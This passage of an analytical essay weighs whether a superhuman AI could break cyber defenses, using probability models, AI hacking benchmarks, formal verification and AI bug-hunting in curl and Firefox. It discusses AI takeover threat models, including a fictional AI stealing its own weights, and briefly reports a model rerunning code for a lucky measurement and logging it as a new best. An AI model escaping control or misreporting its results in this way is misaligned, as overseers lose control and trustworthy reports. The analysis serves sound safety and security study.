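| Nothing yet | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.275 | 0.525 |
| Shows that defenses hold against lesser AI | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Shows that defenses may hold against superhuman AI | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Shows that lesser AI can break in too | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.635 | 0.245 |

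Both people accept the good news about defenses against lesser AI and become less worried, but the news increases their disagreement. The optimist is much reassured because they think the world will probably get a lesser AI. The pessimist thinks it probably won't, so their probability that AI will defeat cyber defenses falls by only 0.03.

Bad news about the same defenses brings the optimist and the pessimist closer together, because it raises the optimist's probability by 0.36 and the pessimist's by only 0.08. So a run of successful attacks by existing AI can shrink this disagreement more than a run of successful defenses, even if both are equally informative about computer security.

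Evidence about defenses against superhuman AI changes the pessimist's probability of H more than the optimist's. If P(H|G) falls from 0.95 to 0.6, the pessimist's probability of H falls by 0.28 and the optimist's by only 0.035. The pessimist would think H less likely than not if P(H|G) fell below 0.575.

The difference between the two people's probabilities for H equals the difference between their probabilities for G, here 0.7, multiplied by the difference between P(H|G) and P(H|not-G). Evidence that brings these two conditional probabilities closer together therefore narrows the disagreement about H.

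Hacking results may also change P(G), because they are partly evidence about how fast AI is improving. Suppose a result is 1.5 times as likely if a broadly superhuman AI is coming as it would be otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the pessimist's P(G) rises from 0.8 to 0.86 and the optimist's from 0.1 to 0.14. If their conditional probabilities stay the same, P(H) rises to 0.84 for the pessimist and 0.31 for the optimist, so they still disagree about as much as before.

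### Debates about methods as proxies

Gavin Runeblade stated the derivation thesis in July 2025, in a thread that Kokotajlo had started on Buterin's criticism. Runeblade wrote that debates about mechanisms seem like "a proxy argument" about how much smarter the AI will be. This was a reply to a comment by Kokotajlo and wasn't about hacking in particular. Kokotajlo had conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the quick bioweapon attack in his scenario, but thought humanity's position would still be grim because the AI would be the better player.

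In the model's terms, Runeblade suspects that the two sides would agree on a high P(H|G) and are really arguing about G. If so, debates about methods go badly for a reason CFAR describes, which is that people spend a long time proving a point that could never have changed the other person's mind. Another commenter, Cody Albert, thought that asking people for the most likely method meant asking them to think like a superintelligence, which they can't do.

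Buterin's own argument doesn't fit the thesis, because he disputes P(H|G). He expected superhuman AI to take longer than it does in the scenario, but he accepted for the sake of argument that it would exist, and still called defeat in cybersecurity "far from a slam-dunk". He argued that if capable bug-finding agents are widely available, developers will end up finding all the bugs before they release their code. He also reasoned in the other direction, arguing that if millions of superintelligent copies could not produce code without critical flaws, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes.

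An optimist could reason this way while being as sure of G as the pessimist is. If P(G) is 0.8, P(H|G) is 0.3 and P(H|not-G) is 0.2, then P(H) is 0.28, almost the same as the other optimist's 0.275. Like Abe and Bob, the two optimists would disagree after learning something new. If a broadly superhuman AI arrived tomorrow, the one who had doubted G would raise the probability of H from 0.275 to 0.95, and the one who had doubted the inference would raise it from 0.28 to 0.3.

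People may disagree about P(H|G), the probability that AI will defeat cyber defenses given superhuman AI, for reasons that have little to do with computer security. Suppose everyone puts the probability of H at 0.98 if the superhuman AI has a long lead over the defenders' AI and at 0.5 if the lead is short. A pessimist who considers a long lead 90% likely gets a P(H|G) of 0.93, and an optimist who considers it 20% likely gets 0.60. They disagree about takeoff and about who will have the best AI, so studying computer security wouldn't settle their disagreement.

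Cyber evidence can help settle a disagreement between a given pessimist and optimist only if they disagree about P(H|G) and the evidence bears on it. A sound proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw clearly bears on it. A network's resistance to this year's models may be much weaker evidence, because a pessimist can accept that result and still put P(H|G) at 0.95.

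## From general intelligence to hacking skill

Someone who puts P(H|G) at 0.95 is nearly certain that a broadly superhuman AI could break into any system it needed to. Pessimists usually support this on general grounds, expecting an AI that thinks better than people in almost every field to think better about computer security too.

### How pessimists put the argument

In Bostrom's account, an AI gains hacking skill as a by-product of improving itself. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* summarizes the reasoning. The AI researches how to build better AI, and this gives it the other "cognitive superpowers", including the power to hack into software across the world. It gains this power regardless of how well people have secured the software.

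Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the nature of superintelligence, which they describe as exceeding every human at almost every mental task. They compare humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military, because the AI could discover strategies that no human can anticipate. Computer chips switch much faster than neurons fire, so it might think thousands of times faster than people, and it could copy itself in minutes. None of these advantages is specific to hacking, but each would help a hacker, who has a lot of code to read and many programs to search. Kraus (2025) reviewed their book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and found its case vivid but unproven.

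They also argue in their book that controlling a superintelligence's goals would be hard partly because the task resembles cybersecurity, where defenses must hold against every odd case that an intelligent adversary might exploit. So their view of security partly supports their pessimism about AI, rather than only following from it.

The most general version was Demski's reply to Buterin, that a superintelligence's method would probably be better than any plan people could name. The comparison is sound, because the AI could consider every plan people have thought of and many more, and the best plan on a longer list is at least as good as the best on a shorter one. An optimist who refutes the named plans one by one therefore hasn't shown that the AI would fail. But if no plan would work, even the best one on the longer list would fail. The reply also concerns takeover in general. An AI that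 found a better method than hacking wouldn't need to break into anything, so its success wouldn't show whether AI can defeat network defenses.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Chess is the usual illustration of this way of thinking. Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a club player, but to predict its moves you would have to play as well as Stockfish does. (Yudkowsky and Soares use Stockfish for another purpose, to explain what they mean when they write that a machine "wants" to win.)

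Chess ratings turn the prediction into a formula. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will score an average of 0.91 per game, and a player rated 800 points above will score 0.99. It uses only the difference in ratings, with no information about openings or tactics.

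The comparison answers a common objection to the pessimists, which is that they can't explain how a superhuman AI would get into a bank. They may still be right that it would, just as we can predict that the club player will lose without knowing the moves beforehand. It is reasonable to ask for the method if the answer would be evidence, but a pessimist's inability to give one is not much evidence against the prediction.

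The chess comparison fails in other ways. The formula applies to games from the usual starting position, where the two sides have equal pieces. In some other positions, such as when only the two kings are left, the game is a draw no matter who is playing, and an attacker may be in the same situation against a small program with a sound proof of correctness. The rules also require a chess player to keep moving and to leave the king on the board, while a hospital can disconnect a machine from the internet. Finally, chess ratings come from a huge record of games, many between very unequal players. There is no such record for hacking, because nobody has yet watched a broadly superhuman AI attack a network.

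Stockfish is also limited to chess, so its victories show that the better chess player wins, not that the more intelligent player does. Before using the comparison, a pessimist has to show that a generally intelligent AI would also be good at hacking.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises.

1. AI will become broadly superhuman.
2. Hacking will be among the abilities it then has.
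3. The systems it targets will contain flaws that it can use.
4. The defenders will not remove those flaws in time.

Together, the premises imply that the AI could break into the systems it needs. The first two imply only something about the AI, that it would be a superb hacker. Premise 3 is about software, and premise 4 is about the people and AIs who look after it.

An AI model can be skilled at hacking and still have little success. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence on the model Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers. But the maintainers of curl, a code library for transferring data, received only one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives from it. curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and other AI tools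 had reportedly scanned it before. The model was as skilled when it examined curl as when it examined Mozilla's Firefox, but curl had far fewer vulnerabilities left to find.

An optimist can therefore accept premises 1 and 2 and still doubt the conclusion. Kraus does something close to this, objecting that "intelligence is not the same as power". In the book's story, a superhuman AI called Sable steals its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Kraus replies that Sable might struggle if AI companies tightened their security. He is challenging premises 3 and 4, not Sable's skill.

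Someone can be nearly certain that a superhuman AI would be skilled at hacking and still be much less sure that it would succeed. For example, suppose they take premise 1 for granted, give premise 2 a probability of 0.95, give premise 3 a probability of 0.8 if premise 2 holds, and give premise 4 a probability of 0.7 if both hold. Then P(H|G) is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.53. For P(H|G) to reach 0.95, the three probabilities would have to average about 0.98.

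### Whether AI will become broadly superhuman

Kraus lists several reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for premise 1. Some company executives openly plan to build superintelligence and have strong profit incentives to succeed. Companies could build AI that automates AI research. And no law of physics requires silicon to remain inferior to brains. These are reasons to expect superintelligence eventually, but Yudkowsky and Soares are uncertain when it will arrive.

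The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a rough measure of how fast AI is improving by combining many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering came out. Models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. The record rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

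No point on this scale means "better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", so extending the line can't show when premise 1 would become true. The index also covers only abilities that someone has built a test for. A person can accept every score and still doubt that the trend leads to an AI with better judgment than people in work that is hard to grade. Hacking results are weak evidence against that doubt, because hacking is one of the easier abilities to grade.

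### Why hacking would be an odd exception

The definition of broadly superhuman AI allows a few exceptions, but hacking is unlikely to be one because so much of it consists of other tasks. A hacker reads code, works out what states a program can get into, writes more code, plans a sequence of steps and sometimes deceives people. If an AI beat the best human programmers, planners and con artists but lost to the best hackers, it would have to be strangely bad at combining its abilities or lack knowledge that hackers have never written down.

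The AI wouldn't need to be a good hacker itself. If it were a superb programmer and AI researcher, it could build a specialized hacking system, much as a bad chess player can run Stockfish.

Benchmark results give some support to the idea that AI abilities rise together. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. Knowing how models rank in mathematics therefore helps considerably in guessing how they rank in coding, but for benchmarks of different kinds, one ranking typically accounts for less than half of the variation in the other (0.68 squared is 0.46).

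These figures don't measure hacking directly, because the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". General capability also rises with a model's release date and the computing power used in training, as Epoch AI warns, so scores on different tests tend to rise together when the tests cover many years of models. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 at almost everything. This pattern is good evidence for premise 2, which concerns an AI far beyond today's, but it helps little in judging which of two rival models from the same month is the better hacker.

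The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found such a case in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which scores several models on two hacking tests. In the first, models write exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview scored 57 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41. The order reversed on the second, a set of puzzles in which the model breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.5 scored 71 and Mythos Preview scored 66.

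### By-product or training target

In April 2026 Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its coding and reasoning, which supports the view that hacking skill follows from general intelligence. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports the stronger claim that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these capabilities, and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a company that tries only to build a better general model will also make it better at hacking.

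*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from training aimed at hacking, rather than from general intelligence alone. The author of this blog post had no inside information and called the idea highly speculative. The post says Mythos Preview was probably the first model that a company had seriously trained on cyberattacks by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Hacking suits this method almost perfectly because there is plenty of open-source software to practice on, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. As evidence, the post cites the model's huge gains in hacking, compared with substantial gains in software engineering and smaller ones in most other areas.

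That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores on many of the other tests were already close to the maximum. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview scored 99.5% on one set of competition mathematics problems, and Claude Opus 4.8, a later but weaker Anthropic model, scored 97.1%. No improvement in mathematical ability could have produced a large gap on that test. On a harder test, which required models to rewrite programs in another programming language, Mythos Preview led 80 to 61. Its lead on exploits was about the same size, 57 to 38.

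Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview also describes a jump in general capability. Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and compared the rate of progress before and after a break point. Progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast afterward, depending on the break point chosen. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large because few tests were hard enough for it, and Anthropic says that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the score. Even so, the result would be unlikely if the model had improved only at hacking.

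Two models from the Chinese lab Z.ai offer something closer to an experiment, because GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and every difference between them comes from later training. *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, says that cyber capability developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up that training, and calls the capability "emergent". But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practice cyber tasks. Z.ai can't have been surprised that the model got better at hacking, though it may not have expected so large a gain.

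Z.ai's own results show which abilities moved. The last two columns are leading American models that the company compared with its own.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 54.7 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| Everyday work with software tools (Toolathlon) | 59.9 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Triggering known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
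| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Exploits built in six hours, out of 869 (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 has nearly caught up with the American models on expert questions and tool use, and is slightly ahead of them on triggering flaws. But it builds about half as many exploits. Models with similar general abilities can therefore differ by a factor of two in a skill that matters a lot to an attacker.

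The two explanations are compatible. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* says that skill in software engineering let the model succeed at its first attacks, which it needed to do because a model that never succeeds has no successes to learn from. On this view, general ability makes hacking learnable, and practice determines how soon the skill appears. That supports premise 2, because a broadly superhuman AI, or the company that built it, would have both the ability and the means to practice.

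### Whether hacking has its own trend

If hacking skill simply followed general skill, the two would speed up and slow down together. Epoch AI built a cyber version of its index to measure hacking separately. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that both versions rest on:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise once a model is good enough. The formula has the same form as the chess formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit the recorded scores.

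Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Comparing these leads with general capability is harder, because the early version of Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general one, and the model isn't among the record holders on Epoch AI's general index. GPT-5.5 Pro is a record holder, but it is only one or two months ahead of a trend line through the record holders with a slope of 14 points a year. The cyber and general estimates are both uncertain, so this is at most a hint that hacking skill advanced faster than other capabilities in the spring of 2026.

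The cyber index can't show whether hacking has improved faster than other abilities over several years, because Epoch AI scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A better measure for that is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long human experts need for it. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months the previous November. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* compares the newer estimate with a figure for software engineering from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, of a doubling every 4.2 months over the same period. A Lyptus Research study, covered by The Decoder, found a doubling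 every 5.7 months for offensive hacking since 2024.

These three rates are close, considering how much they depend on the test conditions. Lyptus found that one model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could process ten million tokens (pieces of text) instead of two million. Hacking and programming seem to have improved at roughly the same speed, as one would expect if both drew on the same underlying abilities. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. Both models had nearly perfect success rates on the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure them well.

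The size of the jump also depends on the part of hacking being tested. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* put Mythos Preview only about two months ahead of trend on AISI's narrow tests of specific skills, and found the data consistent with no lead. Epoch AI traced much of its seven-month estimate to tests of exploit development and simulated network attacks, and was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws. In May, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for vulnerabilities, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

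Progress looks most abrupt in exploit development. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of 898 known flaws, each within two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, did so for 15. In another test, with 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, all the models could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to gain full control of the engine, while no other model did so with any of them in the standard setup.

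But a tenfold jump can come from a much smaller improvement in ability. An exploit usually takes many steps, and all of them have to work. A model that gets each step right 75% of the time completes a ten-step exploit 5.6% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why general progress can look like a sudden breakthrough in hacking. A sharp rise in finished exploits is therefore weak evidence that hacking skill has improved separately from general ability.

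### What open models show

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models in both hacking and general ability. If hacking skill followed general ability exactly, the two lags would be equal.

Epoch AI's figures put open models further behind in cyber capabilities than overall. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had been four months behind overall since January. Its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. The model's overall capabilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, while its cyber capabilities resembled those of Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

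AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* helps explain how such results can disagree. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on narrow tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

| Source | Open model | Lag in hacking | General lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available (general, January to May 2026); GLM-5.3 (hacking, October 2026) | 6–7 months | 4 months |
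| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on narrow tasks, almost 7 on a long attack | Not measured |

The rows use different tests and partly different models, and Epoch AI's two figures are almost five months apart. These differences could produce a gap of two months in either direction. The safest reading is that open models trail by roughly half a year in both respects and nobody has shown a stable difference between the two lags.

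AISI cautions that when a model gets stuck partway through the long attack, the record doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Because the second is a general ability, some of what looks like a lag in hacking may be a lag in general ability that shows up only on long tasks.

### A superhuman hacker that is ordinary elsewhere

Mythos Preview's abilities were already very uneven. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI models could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That month it also asked 18 of its staff about the model's research abilities, and only one thought it could already replace an entry-level scientist or engineer. The staff said it was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, checking its own work and following instructions. When one user asked it to make a program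 run faster, it did so and then ran about 160 more experiments. Most of these reran identical code to get a lucky measurement, and the model recorded one such result as a new best.

AI could well become superhuman at hacking before it becomes broadly superhuman. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a model can practice hacking without human graders, which it can't do for choosing a research direction or running a company. A computer can also check who won a chess game, and machines became superhuman at chess decades ago without becoming good at anything else.

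This strengthens premise 2, since a broadly superhuman AI is unlikely to lack an ability that arrives early. But it also makes the belief in AI hacking less dependent on premise 1. A pessimist who first expected superhuman hackers because they expected superintelligence could stop expecting superintelligence and still expect superhuman hackers.

The two-variable model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a broadly superhuman AI would have superhuman hacking skill with probability 0.98, that such skill leads to success with probability 0.7 (which covers premises 3 and 4), and that no AI succeeds without it. A pessimist puts P(G) at 0.8 and an optimist puts it at 0.1. If superhuman hacking skill has a 0.1 chance of appearing without broad superiority, the pessimist gets 0.56 for P(H) and the optimist gets 0.13. If that chance is 0.6, they get 0.63 and 0.45. The gap between them falls from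 0.43 to 0.19, although neither has changed their estimate of P(G).

Karnofsky also argues that AIs could succeed at break-ins without superintelligence because there could be so many of them. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first AI with human-level abilities could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel. Karnofsky also suspects that companies' servers have plenty of security holes, many of which a fairly competent person could find. If so, that many competent AIs could find a great many holes even if none of them was smarter than a good human engineer.

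The illustration gives every superhuman hacker the same chance of success, which overstates the narrow hacker's chances. A narrow hacker might write perfect exploits and then lose track of a plan that takes weeks. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was far better at network attack than at evasion, and an attacker that defenders notice may not stay inside for long. Attacks like Stuxnet also require knowledge of the target's physical equipment, which the attacker may have to trick people into revealing. A broadly superhuman AI would have fewer such weaknesses. So the belief that AI will write better exploits than any human depends little on G, but the belief that it could plan and finish a long campaign against a defended target depends on G much more.

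## Whether every system can be broken

Premise 3 is that the systems a superhuman AI targets will contain flaws it can exploit. A more intelligent attacker is more likely to find a flaw, but its intelligence doesn't create flaws, so only facts about the systems can support the premise.

People keep finding flaws in most software in use today, which is reason to think it can be broken. The claim that a sufficiently intelligent attacker could break any system anyone could build is much stronger. A single counterexample is enough to refute it, and cryptographers have had one since the 1940s.

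### A cipher that no intelligence can break

The one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message. The sender and receiver share the key in advance, keep it secret and use it only once. To encrypt, the sender turns each letter into a number from 0 (A) to 25 (Z), adds the number for the matching letter of the key, and subtracts 26 if the total is above 25. The receiver subtracts the key to get the message back.

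Suppose the message is NORTH and the key is XMCKL, which encrypts it as KATDS. An attacker who intercepts KATDS can try all 11,881,376 five-letter keys. XMCKL turns it back into NORTH, but SMZKL turns it into SOUTH. Every five-letter message has exactly one key that would have produced KATDS, and the sender was equally likely to have picked any of those keys. Trying them all therefore gives the attacker a list of every possible five-letter message and no new reason to prefer one of them.

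Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a proof of this in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). For every message m and every encrypted text c:

P(m | c) = P(m)

Seeing the encrypted text does not change the probabilities an attacker assigns to the possible messages. Thinking a million times faster doesn't help, because the encrypted text doesn't contain the information the attacker wants.

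One of the proof's conditions is that the sender uses each key only once. If the sender uses a key twice, an attacker can subtract one encrypted text from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two original messages. Codebreakers can often work out both messages from that difference. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic as a result.

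The proof also covers only secrecy. An attacker who guesses that the message is NORTH can change KATDS to PAWDS without knowing the key, and the receiver will read SOUTH.

The claim that every system can be broken is therefore false, but the counterexample is narrow. A one-time pad protects a message in transit between two people who have already exchanged a key, but it doesn't protect the computers at either end. A pessimist can still make the weaker claim that no useful computer could withstand a sufficiently intelligent attacker.

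### How a proof rules out flaws

Formal verification is the main reason to doubt the weaker claim. As Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, engineers write a formal specification of what code must do, then prove mathematically that the code always satisfies it, even in cases nobody thought to test.

In one common flaw, for example, a program copies an incoming message into a space in memory that is too small for it, and overwrites whatever is stored next to that space. Suppose the space has eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. The specification is that the program never writes outside them.

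1. The engineers describe the code in logic. A counter i starts at 0. While i is less than 8 and some of the message is left, the program writes the next character into slot i and adds one to i.
2. They state a fact that should be true before and after every pass through this loop: i is between 0 and 8.
3. They prove that the fact is true at the start, when i is 0.
4. They prove that if it is true before a pass, it is true afterward. A pass happens only when i is less than 8, so adding one gives at most 8.
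5. They conclude that every write goes to a slot from 0 to 7, which is what the specification requires.

A tester can try messages of particular lengths, such as nine characters or nine million, but the proof covers every length. An attacker can't find a message that overflows this space because the proof shows that none exists.

Proofs about real programs have too many steps for people to check by hand, so software checks them. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, because a sound checker rejects any proof with a gap in it, even a convincing one written by an AI.

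The best-known case is seL4, an operating system kernel that controls what every other program may do. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues described how they wrote an abstract specification of the kernel's behavior, a more detailed version, and then 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C. They proved that the C code does only what the detailed version permits, and that the detailed version does only what the abstract specification permits. The kernel therefore cannot overflow its memory in the way the example describes. Later proofs showed that it can stop one program from reading or altering another's data without permission.

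The work took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or roughly half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of C. At that rate, verifying the 40 million lines of Windows XP would take about 90,000 person-years. According to Kleppmann, formal verification is still used mostly in research projects and is uncommon even among engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft.

### The helicopter trials

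DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against hackers in a program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. Kevin Hartnett reported in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Quanta Magazine, 2016) that at the start of the program, the hackers could have taken over Little Bird about as easily as a home Wi-Fi network. The engineers then divided its software into separate compartments and verified the key parts.

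In the summer of 2015, DARPA gave the hackers six weeks with the new version and more access than a real attacker could expect. They started with control of one part of the onboard computer system but failed to get from there to the flight controls.

The proofs implied that no program could cross between compartments as long as the proofs' assumptions were true. The hackers were therefore testing those assumptions, such as that the engineers had set up the compartments correctly and that the hardware behaved as expected. Six weeks of expert effort is decent evidence that the assumptions had no obvious flaw, but it is much weaker evidence about what a superhuman attacker would find.

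The HACMS engineers did not have to verify all of Little Bird's software, because a verified boundary kept flaws elsewhere from reaching the flight controls. If a few thousand lines of code can contain the damage from flaws in millions of others, protecting what matters most in a system like Windows would take far less work than the 90,000 person-years estimated for verifying all of it.

### Falling bug rates

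Most careful programmers don't write proofs, but their code may still be getting safer. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) notes that the number of bugs per thousand lines has been falling in code written with the best security techniques, and he expects this to continue until the "endgame" strongly favors defense. He adds that developers are getting better at isolating programs from one another and at reducing the amount of code that a system's security depends on.

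Isolation matters as much as the bug rate because it reduces the amount of code that a system's security depends on. Suppose programmers leave one exploitable flaw in every 100,000 lines (an invented number). A system whose security depends on ten million lines would have about 100 such flaws. One whose security depends on only 10,000 would have 0.1 on average, so about nine in ten of these small systems would have no flaw, even without a proof that the code is correct. Cutting the flaw rate to a tenth would still leave the large system with about ten.

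The trendline is weak evidence. Buterin took it from a survey by an AI research tool, GPT Deep Research, and it covers only top-quality work. Any bug count also leaves out undiscovered bugs, which are the ones a superhuman attacker would look for. Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most very smart people in cybersecurity.

Buterin expects some bugs to survive because it is difficult to state what people want. He expects others to remain in unimportant software, where companies will use better tools to write more code instead of safer code. He argues that neither kind matters for questions like whether an attacker can take full control of "the thing keeping us alive". This is more convincing for the bugs in unimportant software. A rule about who may log in to a hospital's ventilators is a statement of what people want, and if the hospital gets the rule wrong, code that follows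 it perfectly will still let the attacker in.

### curl and Firefox

The transfer library curl shows how much ordinary care can do to secure software. Its lead developer, Stenberg, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that curl has 176,000 lines of C and perhaps thirty billion installations. Before Mythos Preview examined the code, other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes in under a year.

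Mythos Preview's report in May, which yielded the single low-severity vulnerability, found no memory-safety flaws, such as the overflow in the earlier example. It attributed this to limits the developers had built in throughout the code, such as a maximum size for every buffer.

But many vulnerabilities remained. The June release fixed 18, a record for curl, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) traces one of them to a version from March 2001. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more and that the list from OpenAI's Codex Security was empty. Within days, a system from the security company AISLE produced 29 reports, six of which the maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities. Fort (2026), who filed them, describes the findings in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. AISLE sells the system, but curl's maintainers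 decided which reports were valid.

Reports were still arriving in late October, at about ten a day according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week*. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers, who had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

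So a clean scan shows only that one tool, used in one way, found nothing more. The severity of the flaws is more reassuring. The six from AISLE and the five from November were all low, and the 18 from June were low or medium. When Stenberg wrote in May, curl's last high-severity flaw dated from October 2023. *CVEs*, curl's own list of published flaws, includes none above medium from June or September. If severe flaws were common in curl, this much searching should have found one. In June, SecurityWeek noted that there were no public reports of a successful real-world attack using a curl flaw.

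A pessimist can reply that attackers can combine minor flaws. Epoch AI notes that two of Anthropic's partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, saw Mythos Preview combine several low-severity bugs into a severe exploit. Severity ratings therefore understate how good a target a library full of minor flaws is for an attacker who can do this.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with the model. It rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Two of the bugs it describes were 15 and 20 years old. In April, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

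The comparison with curl is imperfect. A browser is a far bigger program and runs code from every website its user visits. Mozilla also built a system for directing the model at particular files and testing its claims, while curl's result in May came from a single report. And Mozilla rates a bug as high severity by how the program crashes, without checking whether anyone could turn it into an attack. One such bug usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because each website runs in a sandbox, a closed-off compartment that the attacker must also escape.

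The most useful part of Mozilla's account for premise 3 may be what the model failed to do. Human researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with shared templates that the browser's privileged code relied on. Mozilla locked the templates instead of fixing each case. Its logs later showed that Mythos Preview tried this route many times and failed. Like the buffer limits in curl, the change removed a whole family of flaws. It falls short of a proof, but it helps for the same reason a proof does, because a cleverer attacker gains nothing by searching for a kind of flaw that no longer exists.

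Mozilla's belief that the defects are finite is still hard to test. In November, Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that the team was still using leading AI models to find and fix bugs. That month OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Counting published vulnerabilities won't settle the matter either, since Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that the totals are unreliable, partly because companies don't have to publish the ones they find themselves.

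Pessimists sometimes expect a superhuman AI to discover kinds of flaws that nobody has imagined. As of spring 2026, however, Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and Stenberg had seen only new instances of familiar errors. Mozilla expects this to remain true of Firefox because people designed it in separate parts so that they could reason about each one. That is a fair argument about Firefox's code, but both findings come from models that are not broadly superhuman, so they are weak evidence about what a broadly superhuman AI could find.

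### What a proof leaves out

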